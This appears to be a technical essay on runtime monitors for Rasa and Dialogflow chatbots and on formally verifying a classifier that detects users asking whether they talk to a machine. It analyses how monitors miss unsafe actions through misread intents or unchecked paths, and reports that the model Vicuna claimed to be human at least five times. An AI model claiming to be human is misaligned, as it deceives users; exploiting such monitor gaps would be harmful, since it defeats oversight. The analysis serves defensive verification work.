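The monitor also never receives the user's words. The records contain the chatbot's full reply, but the user's side appears only as the message that the operator agent sends after Dialogflow has interpreted the text. If the user answered "yes, that's fine" and Dialogflow misclassified this as a suitability question, the monitor would report a change of subject, and the chatbot would ask for an answer the user had just given. If Dialogflow instead labelled a new question as a confirmation, the monitor would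 raise no alarm, as with the mislabelled restaurant booking.

Even a correct label can lead to the wrong message if the operator agent's plan contains a mistake. RV4Chatbot reduces the number of steps by placing the monitor inside the chatbot framework, where it can read the intents directly.

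## Monitoring a factory-design chatbot in Rasa and Dialogflow

Ferrando, Gatti and Mascardi (2023) built RV4Rasa, which attaches a monitor to the chatbot framework. The monitor receives each intent directly instead of through messages between agents. A year later, Gatti and colleagues generalised the tool as RV4Chatbot, a design for any intent-based framework, and built a second version, RV4Dialogflow.

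Both papers use a chatbot that arranges robots and furniture on a simulated factory floor. Gatti and Mascardi (2022) had introduced it in *Towards VEsNA, a Framework for Managing Virtual Environments via Natural Language Agents* so that owners of small factories could try out layouts without learning to program a simulator. The owner types, for example, "Add a Yaskawa MA2010 in front on the right" (the MA2010 is a welding robot). Dialogflow labels this as a request to add an object and extracts the robot's name and the two parts of its position. A software agent forwards them to Unity, a game engine, which converts the words into coordinates and draws the robot. The floor has nine such positions. The owner can also place an object relative to an earlier one ("left of Yaskawa MA2010") or remove it.

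Gatti and colleagues call a conversation unsafe if, for example, the user asks to put an object where another already stands, or too close to it. The same sentence can be safe at the start of a conversation and unsafe later, so the monitor has to keep track of what came before.

### Two checks in every turn

RV4Chatbot wraps the part of the chatbot that chooses actions in an extra component, the decision wrapper. A turn then has eight steps:

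1. The user types a sentence.
2. The NLU component converts it into an intent with parameters.
3. The decision wrapper sends these to the monitor.
4. The monitor returns a verdict on the request.
5. The chatbot chooses an action, and the wrapper sends this to the monitor too.
6. The monitor returns a verdict on the action.
7. The chosen action goes to the component that carries it out.
8. The chatbot replies to the user.

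The verdict in step 4 can block a user's request for an occupied position, and the verdict in step 6 can stop the chatbot from mishandling a harmless request, for example by giving the coordinates of an object that nobody added.

Only a false verdict interrupts the conversation. The chatbot then explains the problem and waits for another message. An inconclusive verdict has to count as permission, because a rule about a whole conversation usually stays undecided while the conversation continues.

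In this design, the monitor can be any program that reads one event at a time and returns true, false or inconclusive. Gatti and colleagues used RML, the language from the hospital system, partly because they already knew it well.

### Recovery in Rasa, prevention in Dialogflow

Gatti and colleagues write that in the general design, "no unsafe actions are performed" after a false verdict on either the request or the action. They acknowledge that their Rasa version doesn't achieve this.

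Rasa chooses actions by means of policies. Each policy looks at the conversation so far and scores the possible next actions, and Rasa carries out the best-scoring action from the highest-ranked policy. It then consults the policies again, and continues until they choose to wait for the user. RV4Rasa adds one more policy, which reports events to the monitor. These lines in the configuration file switch it on:

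```
- name: policies.monitorPolicy.MonitorPolicy
  priority: 6
  error_action: "utter_error_message"
```

As long as the monitor finds no violation, this policy returns no scores, and the other policies determine the next action as usual. After a violation, it selects the error message, which overrides the other policies' choices because this policy has high priority in Rasa.

A policy bases its prediction on past actions, so the added policy learns of a wrong action only after Rasa has executed it. It can then stop the chatbot, which allows recovery (noticing the mistake and repairing it) but not prevention. Gatti and colleagues accepted this limitation because the policy is easy to install. A developer adds one 150-line file and the three lines above, and changes nothing else in the chatbot.

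They state the limitation without exceptions, but it should matter less for bad requests than for bad actions. Rasa consults its policies after interpreting a message and before acting on it. If the added policy reports the user's message to the monitor then, the policy can select the error message before Rasa places anything. But the policy cannot detect in advance a wrong action that the chatbot chooses in response to an acceptable request.

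Dialogflow runs in Google's cloud and offers no comparable place for an extra policy. It also forwards a message to an outside program only if the developer has switched on forwarding for that intent, so an outside monitor would normally miss some of the conversation. Gatti and colleagues wrote a 190-line script that takes an exported Dialogflow chatbot and generates an altered chatbot that forwards every message, along with a Python program that receives the messages and reproduces the original conversation flow. They also call this program a policy, although it sits between the user and the chatbot and controls the whole exchange.

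The generated program treats each user message, reply and action as an event. It sends the event to the monitor before putting the reply in the chat or performing the action. If the monitor reports a violation, the program substitutes an error action. RV4Dialogflow can therefore prevent a wrong action, as the general design is meant to, but it is more complicated to install.

This difference matters little on a simulated floor, since the chatbot can delete a misplaced robot. It would matter much more if the chatbot controlled a real robot arm or sent a customer a message it couldn't take back.

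Checking first is necessary for prevention, but not sufficient. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026), a follow-up on AI agents, proves that a monitor prevents every unsafe effect if four conditions hold. Every effect must pass through a checkpoint. Checks and effects must happen one at a time, so that each verdict reflects the current state. The monitor must reject every unsafe effect while the system is still holding it back. A rejection or a failure must stop the effect from going ahead.

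RV4Rasa doesn't hold back the chatbot's actions, so it fails the third condition. RV4Dialogflow holds back actions that go through the generated program, but a colleague who drags a robot across the floor in Unity bypasses the checkpoint. Gatti and colleagues don't discuss what the program should do if the monitor crashes or never responds. Letting the action go ahead would keep the chatbot working but break the fourth condition.

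### The rule against occupied positions

Gatti and colleagues tested three properties and printed one of them in full, the rule that nobody may add an object to an occupied position. With shorter names, it reads:

```
1  AddObject = { let x, y;
2      (from_user /\ add(x, y))
3      (from_bot /\ added)
4      (not_add(x, y)* /\ AddObject) }
```

Line 1 introduces two variables for the coordinates of one object. In line 2, `from_user` matches any message from the user to the chatbot, and `add(x, y)` matches any event with the intent `add_object`. The event's horizontal and vertical slots supply the values of `x` and `y`. Together, `from_user` and `add(x, y)` match one user request to add an object at `(x, y)`.

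Line 3 then requires the chatbot to announce that it has added the object. The term `added` matches an event in which the chatbot's last action was `utter_add_object`.

Line 4 applies to the rest of the conversation. The event type `not_add(x, y)` doesn't appear in the printed list of definitions, but its name suggests that it matches everything except a request to add an object at `(x, y)`. The star repeats it, which bans adding another object at that position. The `/\` combines this ban with `AddObject`, the rule's own name, so the conversation must both respect the ban and satisfy the whole rule again, with new values for `x` and `y`. Each new object therefore adds a ban, and the earlier bans still apply.

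Suppose a user adds a robot at (3, 5), then a table at (1, 2), and then asks for another robot at (3, 5):

| Event | What the rest of the conversation must satisfy |
|---|---|
| User asks for a robot at (3, 5) | an announcement, then `not_add(3, 5)* /\ AddObject` |
| Chatbot announces the robot | `not_add(3, 5)* /\ AddObject` |
| User asks for a table at (1, 2) | the ban on (3, 5) throughout, and an announcement followed by `not_add(1, 2)* /\ AddObject` |
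| Chatbot announces the table | `not_add(3, 5)* /\ not_add(1, 2)* /\ AddObject` |
| User asks for a robot at (3, 5) | nothing can satisfy the rule any more, so the verdict is false |

The last request is a valid start to a new round of `AddObject`, and it respects the ban on (1, 2), but it violates the ban on (3, 5). RML accepts an event in an intersection only if both sides accept it, as *A deterministic event calculus for effective runtime verification* (Ancona, Franceschini and colleagues, 2019) specifies, so the monitor rejects the request.

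Before the last event, the verdict is "currently false", because `AddObject` always requires another addition and no finite conversation can complete it. The guide *Runtime Monitoring Language* explains that the monitor for such a rule can only return "currently false" or "false". An exclamation mark after the rule would make it accept unfinished conversations and change "currently false" to "currently true". This would make no practical difference here, because RV4Chatbot lets the conversation continue after either verdict.

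Ordinary temporal logic could express this rule for a floor with nine positions, with one copy of the rule for each position. With RML's variables, a single rule covers any number of positions, including ones the developer didn't list in advance.

### Using a position again

People who plan a layout move things around. A user who removes the robot at (3, 5) should be able to put a table there, but the printed formula doesn't allow it.

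The formula fails even earlier, at the removal. After the chatbot has announced an object, the right-hand side of line 4 requires the next event to be another request to add something. "Remove robot 1" is not such a request, so the monitor reports a violation. It also reports one when the user asks to add an object relative to another, because that request has a separate intent.

A filter that hides everything except additions at stated positions and their announcements would get rid of these false alarms. But it would also hide the removal, so the ban on (3, 5) would last until the end of the conversation. Gatti and colleagues explain that a position is empty if the user hasn't already asked to put objects there, which is correct only as long as nobody removes anything.

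A repair has to end the ban when the object goes. Users refer to an object by its name when they remove it, not by its position, so the rule has to remember which object stands where. The chatbot already states the name of each object when it announces it, so line 3 could store the name in another variable, `n`. Line 4 would become:

```
(keep(x, y, n)* removed(n) all) /\ AddObject
```

Here `keep` matches any event except an addition at `(x, y)` or the removal of object `n`, and `all` allows anything to follow. `AddObject` would also need a branch that skips removals and other unrelated events.

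The ban would never end if `not_add(x, y)*` were left as it was and simply followed by `removed(n) all`. Ancona and colleagues define the language so that, when two expressions follow each other, the one on the left matches every event it can. A removal is not an addition, so `not_add(x, y)*` would match the removal too.

The new event type `removed(n)` should match the chatbot's report that the object has gone, not the user's request to remove it, because the position is still occupied if the removal fails. Ferrando makes this distinction between attempts and completed effects central to the 2026 design.

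### Relative positions and confidence scores

The second property concerns requests such as "Add a robot on the left of Robot3". Robot3 must be on the floor when the user makes the request, so this property does have to track removals. If a user adds Robot3, puts a table to its left and then removes Robot3, a later request to put a box behind Robot3 violates the property.

Gatti and colleagues describe this rule without printing it. It uses eight event types, compared with four in the occupied-position rule. A union allows for two cases, in which either the user later removes the object and nobody may refer to it afterwards, or the object stays. A shuffle allows additions relative to one object to alternate with additions unrelated to it.

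The occupied-position rule doesn't account for these relative additions. If a user puts a box "right of table 1", the request contains "right" and "table 1" but no coordinates, and Unity works out where the box goes. Under the printed formula, that place still counts as free, so another rule would have to protect it.

In the original VEsNA system, Unity itself checks whether a place is already taken before it adds an object, and returns an error if so. For this rule, the monitor is largely a backup. It would be more useful for requirements that Unity doesn't check. Gatti and colleagues mention spacing rules from safety regulations as an example, but none of their three properties covers spacing.

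The remaining property requires the NLU component's confidence to exceed 60% for every observed message. RML can attach a numerical condition to an event type, so the rule could look like this:

```
confident matches {confidence: c} with c > 0.6;
Main = from_user >> confident*;
```

The filter `>>` restricts the rule to the user's messages, since the chatbot's own actions don't need interpreting. Checking this property requires no memory, because each message passes or fails independently of the others.

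### What happens after a violation

When the monitor rejects a request, the chatbot explains the problem and waits for a new message. Presumably the user can then choose another position. But a verdict of false is final, so if the user who asked twice for (3, 5) now asks for the empty position (2, 5), a monitor that applies the definition strictly will reject this request and every later one.

The confidence rule makes this worse. It is ordinary for a sentence to score 55%, and the chatbot should then ask the user to rephrase it. A strict monitor would instead end the useful part of the conversation at the first unclear message.

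Gatti and colleagues don't explain how their monitor continues after a violation. The obvious solution, restarting it, would erase all the bans, so the user could ask for (3, 5) a third time and get it.

Ferrando discusses this problem in general terms and warns against routine restarts for the same reason. A better solution is to check only whether the current request is safe given what has actually happened so far. For the factory chatbot, this means checking each request against the objects now on the floor. The rejected request for (3, 5) put nothing on the floor, so it does not affect whether (2, 5) is free. The system can still log the rejected request for later review.

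### A conversation of twelve messages

Gatti and colleagues ran a scripted conversation on both platforms to test whether monitoring slows a chatbot down. The chatbot recognised three intents: adding an object, adding one relative to another, and removing one. It extracted five entities: the object, its horizontal position, its vertical position, the relative position and the reference object. They replaced Unity with a simple text program because they wanted to time the monitoring.

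The script contained 12 messages, six that added objects and six that removed them. Gatti and colleagues repeated it with no monitor, with a dummy monitor that always returned true, and with a real monitor that checked the three properties. The dummy monitor serves as a control because any delay it causes comes from sending events back and forth. Any further delay with the real monitor comes from evaluating the properties.

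They found negligible overhead in all cases. The only noticeable delay was on the first message in Rasa. It occurred because Rasa sets up the objects it needs for a conversation only when that message arrives, and it was unrelated to the monitor.

This is good evidence for short conversations with a few rules, but weaker evidence for long ones. Under the printed formula, the monitor has to compare each new event with one ban for every object added so far, so a session with several hundred additions would require many more comparisons. Gatti and colleagues say they still have to test larger numbers of properties, intents and simultaneous conversations.

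There is much less evidence that the monitor catches violations. Gatti and colleagues summarise their qualitative experiments by saying that "the monitor always works as expected". They don't say how many violations they tried, what kinds they were, or whether the monitor ever raised a false alarm.

No two of the 12 messages name the same position, so they never test whether the occupied-position rule rejects a repeated request. None of them puts anything in a place freed by a removal, so the script wouldn't reveal a ban that lasts too long either. One message may contain an accidental violation. It is a request to remove "box 0", but only one box has been added, and the script numbers its tables and robots from 1. This is probably a slip in the script or a quirk of the numbering, and Gatti and colleagues don't comment on it.

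The script's second message also shows that the monitor in the tests can't have applied the printed formula to every event. That message adds a box relative to a table, which would be a violation under the formula alone, so the tested version must have used a filter or some other addition.

### When the chatbot gets the position wrong

All three rules apply to the structured request, which may differ from what the user typed. Suppose a robot stands at (3, 5), and a user types "Add a robot in position (3, 5)", but the NLU component mistakenly extracts (3, 4). The monitor finds no ban on (3, 4) and lets the request through, even though the request the user typed was unsafe.

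The consequences depend on who acts on the request. In the simulation, Unity receives the same wrong coordinates and puts the new robot at (3, 4). No objects collide, so the simulated floor still obeys the rule and passes Unity's own check. But the user now has a layout they didn't request and doesn't know that (3, 5) was taken. The two robots also stand next to each other, possibly closer than safety regulations allow. If a technician instead installed a real robot from the user's written instructions, the technician would try to put it in an occupied spot that the monitor had apparently approved.

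The same mistake can cause a false alarm. If the existing robot stands at (3, 4) and the user asks for the free position (3, 5), the monitor will reject a safe request.

The confidence rule offers little protection. Gatti and colleagues describe Dialogflow's score as a measure of confidence in the intent, so it can be 99% for a request to add something even when the component gets the position wrong. Rasa gives entities their own scores, so a developer could write a stricter rule that checks these as well.

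The rule would let mistakes through even if the scores were perfectly calibrated. A message that scores 0.61 passes, but the component would misinterpret about 39% of messages with that score. If all 12 messages in a conversation scored 0.95 and errors were independent, every message would pass, but the component would still misinterpret at least one of them in about 46% of such conversations.

Nor can a better formula help. Compare the conversation above with another in which the user really does ask for (3, 4) and the component extracts it correctly. The earlier messages are the same. The monitor should reject the request for (3, 5) and accept the one for (3, 4), but it receives identical events in both conversations, so it has to return the same verdict. Ferrando states the general condition for an exact monitor. If `obs(t)` is what the monitor receives from a conversation `t`, and `b(t)`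 is the correct answer for that conversation, then for any two possible conversations:

`obs(t) = obs(t')` must imply `b(t) = b(t')`

Ferrando proves that an exact monitor exists if and only if this condition holds, and here it does not. A cautious monitor could reject every request that might be a misinterpretation of an unsafe one, but that would rule out almost any position and make the chatbot useless.

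The monitor needs more information to tell the two conversations apart. One option is for the chatbot to repeat the position before it acts ("A robot at (3, 4), is that right?") and for the rule to require a confirmation. This adds an exchange for each object, and the answer goes through the same NLU component. But if the user reads the question carefully, a wrong position would get through only if the chatbot also misinterpreted the user's "no". If each error happened independently one time in ten, both would happen about one time in a hundred.

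## Verifying the classifier that recognises "Are you a robot?"

The hospital and factory monitors use the intent reported by the NLU component without checking it. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, tried to prove that a classifier correctly recognises one intent, the user asking whether the chatbot is human. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, developed this work into a general method.

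Since 2 August 2026, providers in the EU have had to make sure people know from the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A fixed notice at the start of the chat can meet that duty without a classifier. A classifier is more relevant to Utah Code's *Required disclosures* (2025), which requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it if the customer clearly and unambiguously asks.

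People phrase the question "Are you a robot?" in many ways, such as "Am i texting to a real human?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?". A classifier that gets 93% of its test sentences right may still fail on a phrasing that nobody tested. Casadio and colleagues therefore try to prove that the classifier labels a whole family of phrasings correctly.

### From sentences to regions

The classifier has two stages. First, an embedding network, which other researchers trained in advance, turns the sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space with many dimensions. Sentences with similar meanings should end up close together. A much smaller network then classifies the vector as positive (the chatbot should disclose that it is a machine) or negative (anything else).

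A verifier takes a region of the space and tries to prove that the small network gives every point in it the same class. Testing could not show this, because a region contains infinitely many points.

The simplest region is the epsilon-ball, which contains every point within a distance ε of one embedded sentence `x`:

`B(x, ε) = { z : ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε }`

Researchers usually measure the distance as the largest difference in any one coordinate, so the "ball" is a cube with sides of length 2ε, whatever the sentence means.

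A hyper-rectangle can take meaning into account. The developer embeds a sentence together with several paraphrases, and in each dimension the region runs from the smallest value among them to the largest. If the points lie along a diagonal, most of this box is empty. A rotated hyper-rectangle fits such points more closely. The developer rotates the data so that the directions in which the points vary most line up with the axes, then draws the box. Casadio and colleagues call regions built from paraphrases semantic subspaces and call fixed-size cubes geometric subspaces.

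The tightest option would be the convex hull, the shape a rubber sheet would take if stretched around the points, but it is infeasible to compute in many dimensions. The computing time grows as `N^(n/2)` for `N` points in `n` dimensions. The 2022 study had 1,904 positive sentences in 384 dimensions, so `N^(n/2)` is a number with about 630 digits.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose "Are you a robot?" has the invented embedding (1, 1), and three paraphrases land at (3, 4), (4, 3) and (6, 6). The small network computes:

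```
h1 = max(0, y − x)
h2 = max(0, x − y)
score = 1.5 − h1 − h2
```

The classifier chooses the positive class if the score is above 0. The functions `h1` and `h2` are ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

The plain rectangle runs from 1 to 6 in both directions and has an area of 25. Its corner (1, 6) scores 1.5 − 5 = −3.5, so the proof fails, even though there may be no sentence near that corner.

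Turning the data by 45 degrees gives a rectangle with the bounds `2 ≤ x + y ≤ 12` and `−1 ≤ y − x ≤ 1`. It contains the same four sentences but has an area of only 10. Inside it, the difference between `x` and `y` is never more than 1, so the score is at least 0.5 and the proof succeeds.

Small squares around the four sentences, with ε = 0.2, also pass. The worst case is the square around (3, 4), where `y − x` can reach 1.4, which still gives a score of 0.1.

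Now suppose users come up with three new phrasings, which land at (2, 2), (5, 5) and (7, 7):

| Regions | Proved positive | New phrasings inside |
|---|---|---|
| Four squares, ε = 0.2 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Plain rectangle | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Rotated rectangle | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |

The middle column shows verifiability, Casadio and colleagues' term for the percentage of regions that the verifier can prove. The last column shows generalisability, the percentage of new phrasings that fall inside the regions. Raising one tends to lower the other. A smaller region is easier to prove because it contains fewer points where the network could go wrong, but it is less likely to contain anything a user might type.

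### How a complete solver finds the proof

The proof for the rotated rectangle was easy to see because the network has only two neurons. A program might instead bound each neuron separately. `h1` and `h2` can each range from 0 to 1 in this region, so the program would calculate a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 for the score and return "unknown". This bound is too low because the two neurons can't both be positive at once.

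Marabou, a complete solver, instead searches the region for a counterexample, which is a point with a score of 0 or less. It can split the search into two cases at each neuron. If `y ≥ x`, then `h2` is 0 and the score is `1.5 − (y − x)`, which is at least 0.5. If `y < x`, then `h1` is 0 and the score is above 0 by the same reasoning. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for the whole region. Within each case, all the constraints are linear, so standard algorithms can solve them.

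With 128 neurons there could be 2^128 cases. Marabou avoids most of them by first calculating bounds for every neuron, because a neuron whose input is always positive in the region needs no split. Given enough time, a complete solver returns either a proof or a counterexample. Casadio and colleagues also use ERAN, which they run as an incomplete verifier. It approximates the neurons' behaviour much less crudely than the example above does, but it can still fail to prove a true property.

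### One region for the whole intent

The 2022 study used R-U-A-Robot, a public collection of sentences that ask, or seem to ask, whether the other party is a machine. Casadio and colleagues tried to enclose all the positive training sentences in one region, or a few large ones, that excluded every negative one. A flat boundary could almost separate the classes, and the classifier got 95–96% of the test sentences right. ERAN still failed to verify any region in the full 384 dimensions.

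With the vectors compressed to 30 dimensions, ERAN verified two small regions, one containing six training sentences and the other three. The three were "who am i chatting with?" and two versions of it with typos. Even these proofs worked only for networks trained specifically for robustness.

Epsilon-balls were no better. The largest ε that ERAN could verify was 0.001, while the closest sentences in the dataset were about 0.05 apart. A ball of that size probably contains no sentence except the one at its centre.

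### One region for each sentence

The 2025 paper gives each positive sentence its own region. A tool called ANTONIO generates variations of the sentence, embeds them and draws the rotated box. Some variations contain typing errors, and others repeat, drop or reorder words or change the tense. A language model also rewrites whole sentences. The first experiments use Polyjuice for this, and later ones use Vicuna.

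The classifier has 30 inputs, a hidden layer of 128 neurons and two outputs, for a total of about 4,200 adjustable parameters. The smallest embedding network in front of it has 22 million.

R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 sentences. Casadio and colleagues merged its 680 ambiguous sentences with the 2,720 positive ones, on the principle that an unnecessary disclosure does little harm. Their second dataset has 2,917 questions, of which 1,417 are medical, and the task there is to recognise medical questions so that the chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. These are the results for a network with ordinary training:

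| Dataset | Regions | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | New phrasings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | not reported | 1.95% |
| Robot | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot | Semantic, word changes | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | not reported | 0.09% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical | Semantic, rewritten sentences | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

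Cubes face a severe trade-off between volume and verifiability. Making the sides ten times longer multiplies the volume by 10^30, but on the robot data ERAN then verifies none of the cubes instead of most of them. Anyone who reported only verifiability would choose the tiny cubes, which are nearly useless.

Semantic regions do better on both measures. On the robot data, their average volume is close to that of the larger cubes, so the improvement must come mostly from their shape. On the medical data, they are about 200 times larger than those cubes and still easier to verify, although they contain hardly any more of the new phrasings.

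The last column counts phrasings inside all the regions, including the ones that neither verifier could prove. The 47.67% is therefore not the share of phrasings with a guarantee, since Marabou proved only about one in nine of the regions counted.

### Training the network to be provable

Casadio and colleagues compare three ways of making the network easier to verify. Data augmentation adds the altered sentences to the training data. Adversarial training searches a region for a point that the network handles badly, moving step by step in the direction that increases the network's error, and then trains the network to classify that point correctly. The search usually covers a cube. Semantically robust training searches the semantic region instead, with a different step size for each dimension because this region is a box that is wider in some directions than in others.

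These are the percentages of semantic regions that Marabou proved after each kind of training:

| Training | Robot, word changes | Medical, rewritten sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.69% | 61.57% |
| Data augmentation | 11.30% | 38.22% |
| Adversarial, on cubes with ε = 0.05 | 41.93% | 66.22% |
| Adversarial, on semantic regions | 45.12% | 82.24% |

Semantically robust training lowers test accuracy by about one percentage point on each dataset, which seems worthwhile. Augmentation doesn't help with these regions, because adding points doesn't control what the network does between them. On the medical data, augmentation does a lot of harm.

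Casadio and colleagues conclude that robust training works because it uses knowledge of the semantic regions. The medical results fit this conclusion well. On the robot data, however, training on plain cubes produces 30 of the 33 percentage points gained, so most of the benefit there comes from adversarial training on regions of roughly the right size.

The percentage of regions proved also depends on the verifier. On the best medical combination, another tool, αβ-CROWN, proved 88.41% of the regions, compared with Marabou's 82.24%. A region can't have both a proof and a counterexample, so Marabou presumably ran out of time on at least some of the regions that only αβ-CROWN proved. A low percentage can therefore reflect the verifier's limits as well as faults in the network.

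In a later experiment, they combined typing errors, word changes and Vicuna's rewritten sentences, and counted only phrasings inside proved regions. With the best training, Marabou proved 21.89% of the robot regions, and those proved regions contained 21.65% of the phrasings. For the medical data, the figures were 73.47% and 70.6%.

Even these numbers probably overstate how well the method works. The "new" phrasings are automatic variations of the training sentences, produced by the same procedure as the variations that define the regions. If the two sets are largely the same, that would explain why the percentage of phrasings covered so closely follows the percentage of regions proved. Questions from real users who had never seen the dataset would be a much better test.

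### The embedding gap

Everything so far assumes that the points in a region represent sentences with the right meaning. The embedding gap is the mismatch between a region's geometry and the meaning of the sentences it is supposed to represent.

Most points correspond to no sentence, which is part of the problem. A verifier can reject a region because of a point like (1, 6) in the example, which no user could produce. It can also verify a region whose only sentence is the original. Nobody can run the embedding backwards to list the sentences in a region, because it has no inverse.

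A sentence with the wrong meaning can also fall inside the rectangle. One of the positive sentences in the paper is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?". When asked to rephrase it, Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. Suppose this sentence falls at (4.5, 4) in the two-dimensional example, which is inside the rotated rectangle. It gets a score of 1, so the network labels it as a question about identity. The proof is still valid, but it guarantees the wrong label for this sentence.

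The mistake is harmless here because the chatbot merely says it is a machine when nobody asked. It would be dangerous if the verified class were "safe to answer" and included a harmful request.

Casadio and colleagues measured the problem with the embedding error, the percentage of regions that contain at least one sentence from another class. They generated 40,270 variations of negative sentences in the robot data and checked which regions they fell into. At worst, three of the 3,400 regions contained a variation, an embedding error of 0.09%. They found none in the medical regions and concluded that the effect doesn't seem severe in practice.

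That conclusion is too optimistic, because the measure wouldn't count the paper's own example. The sentence about taking pleasure in conversation is a variation of a positive sentence but no longer has the same meaning, and the measure covers only variations of negative sentences. Such changes in meaning are common. When two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's rewritten sentences from the robot data, one judged that 20% no longer fit their label, and the other put the figure at 24%. They often disagreed about which sentences had changed class, so the exact rate is uncertain. But any mislabelled sentence used to build a region is inside that region by construction.

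Casadio and colleagues try to remove bad paraphrases by discarding any whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original's. With the smallest embedding network, this removes about a third of Vicuna's versions of the positive robot sentences and raises the share of proved regions from 15.92% to 21.89%. But the filter relies on the same embedding that causes the problem, so it will keep any bad paraphrase that the embedding wrongly puts next to the original.

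### What the guarantee is worth

The theorem guarantees that a network with a few thousand parameters gives the same label to every point in certain boxes. It doesn't cover the embedding network or the step that reduces that network's output to 30 numbers. Verifying the embedding network as well would mean applying these methods to a transformer thousands of times larger. The theorem also doesn't cover phrasings that fall outside the boxes, where the only evidence of the classifier's reliability is its test accuracy.

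Casadio and colleagues propose using the classifier as a filter in front of a language model. Questions about identity would get a scripted reply, and everything else would go to the model. To test whether the filter was necessary, they also asked Vicuna to handle the robot questions itself by giving a fixed answer. Vicuna scored about 55% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed questions and false alarms, compared with 91–93% for the small classifier. It claimed to be human at least five times. Vicuna is an early open model, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

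For such a filter, a developer could get the same guarantee without proving anything about the network. The chatbot could check every message against all 3,400 boxes and disclose whenever one of them contains it, whatever the network's label. Checking one box takes at most 60 comparisons, two for each dimension. This would guarantee disclosure in every region, including the 78% that Marabou couldn't prove. Casadio and colleagues suggest something close to this, using the verified regions alongside the network. A better solver wouldn't help with the hard part, which is making sure that the boxes contain the right sentences.

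### Regions made of text

Some newer methods avoid empty regions by defining the allowed changes on the text itself. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) covers every string within a given number of character edits, such as inserting or deleting a letter, so every point in the region is something a user could type. The method works for convolutional classifiers, a simpler design than the transformer, and it covers typing errors but not rephrasings such as "Am I speaking with a person?".

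*S-GBT* (2026) aims to certify that the label stays the same however many words in the sentence are replaced by synonyms. A ten-word sentence with eight synonyms for each word has 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, versions. But the method treats a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space as its synonyms, so it still depends on an embedding to decide which replacements preserve meaning.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) checks the embedding directly. For each sentence, someone supplies a finite list of edits that keep the meaning and another of edits that change it. The method takes the squared distance from the original sentence to the nearest meaning-changing edit and subtracts the squared distance to the farthest meaning-preserving one. A positive result means the embedding separates the two lists around that sentence, and zero or less counts as a failure.

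The method scales all vectors to length one, but the two-dimensional example omits that step. The farthest true paraphrase of the sentence at (1, 1) is at (6, 6), a squared distance of 50. The sentence about taking pleasure in conversation, at (4.5, 4), has a squared distance of only 21.25. Subtracting 50 from 21.25 gives −28.75, so the check would catch the error that the proof about the network did not reveal, but only if someone had already put the conversation sentence on the right list.

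## Why the structured-request assumption fails for end-to-end language models

The hotel-booking model, the hospital and factory monitors and the verified classifier all involve chatbots that turn a message into a readable record before replying. Gatti and colleagues leave their requirement for a chatbot implicit in its architecture, because Rasa and Dialogflow meet it automatically. An end-to-end language model doesn't, and splitting the requirement into parts shows which ones are missing.

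### Five conditions

| Condition | Why the factory monitor needs it | In a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| The interpretation is available as data | Otherwise the monitor has no event to check | Holds by construction |
| It comes from a known vocabulary | The rule names `add_object`, so the chatbot must use that label and no synonym | Holds by construction |
| It matches what the user meant | Otherwise the monitor checks a request that nobody made | Only estimated |
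| The reply and action depend on the message only through it | Otherwise the chatbot can act on something the monitor never received | Holds by construction, with an exception for custom code |
| The meaning of each reply is fixed in advance | `utter_add_object` must always announce a new object | Holds by construction |

A developer can read the code to confirm that a property holds by construction, but has to measure accuracy on data. Khojah and colleagues measured accuracy on particular test sentences, and future users may phrase things differently.

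The fixed vocabulary also makes some errors more likely. Dialogflow matches each message to the nearest intent, and the factory chatbot in the timing tests had only three. If a user asks "Would a robot fit at (3, 5)?", none of the three is right. Unless a fallback intent catches the message, the component may well label it `add_object`, and the chatbot will place a robot that the user was only asking about.

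The requirement that the reply depend on the message only through the record is the least obvious. As a formula, it is:

`reply = g(r1, …, rn, d)`

Here `r1` to `rn` are the structured requests so far, and `d` is whatever the chatbot looks up, such as the objects on the floor. The user's words don't appear. Two messages that produce the same record at the same point in a conversation must therefore get the same reply, unless the chatbot picks among stock phrases at random. The table has an exception because Rasa's record includes the original text alongside the intent. A custom action is ordinary Python code, so it could read that text, and the monitor wouldn't detect it.

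A fixed meaning doesn't make a reply true. `utter_add_object` announces a new object even if Unity failed to draw it.

### "Add a robot in position (3, 5)"

An end-to-end language model that has the layout rules in its instructions and can only write text might answer the factory request with "Sure! The robot is now at (3, 5), just behind the table."

No component has produced `add_object` with the values 3 and 5. The network's internal numbers may well encode them, and researchers have tools that put some of those numbers into words. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three such tools. A second model read a transcript and had to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the first model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant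 part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's outputs explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour. The same kinds of tool have helped to uncover quirks that researchers deliberately trained into models, but they are far less dependable than reading a 3 from a slot in a structured request.

An end-to-end language model also has no known vocabulary of requests. It has a list of tokens, but nobody has listed the requests it may recognize in a sentence. This flexibility is a large part of its appeal. For example, it can probably handle "Put a robot wherever it won't block the door", which matches no intent in the factory chatbot. But without defined intents, there is no `add_object` request for a rule to apply to.

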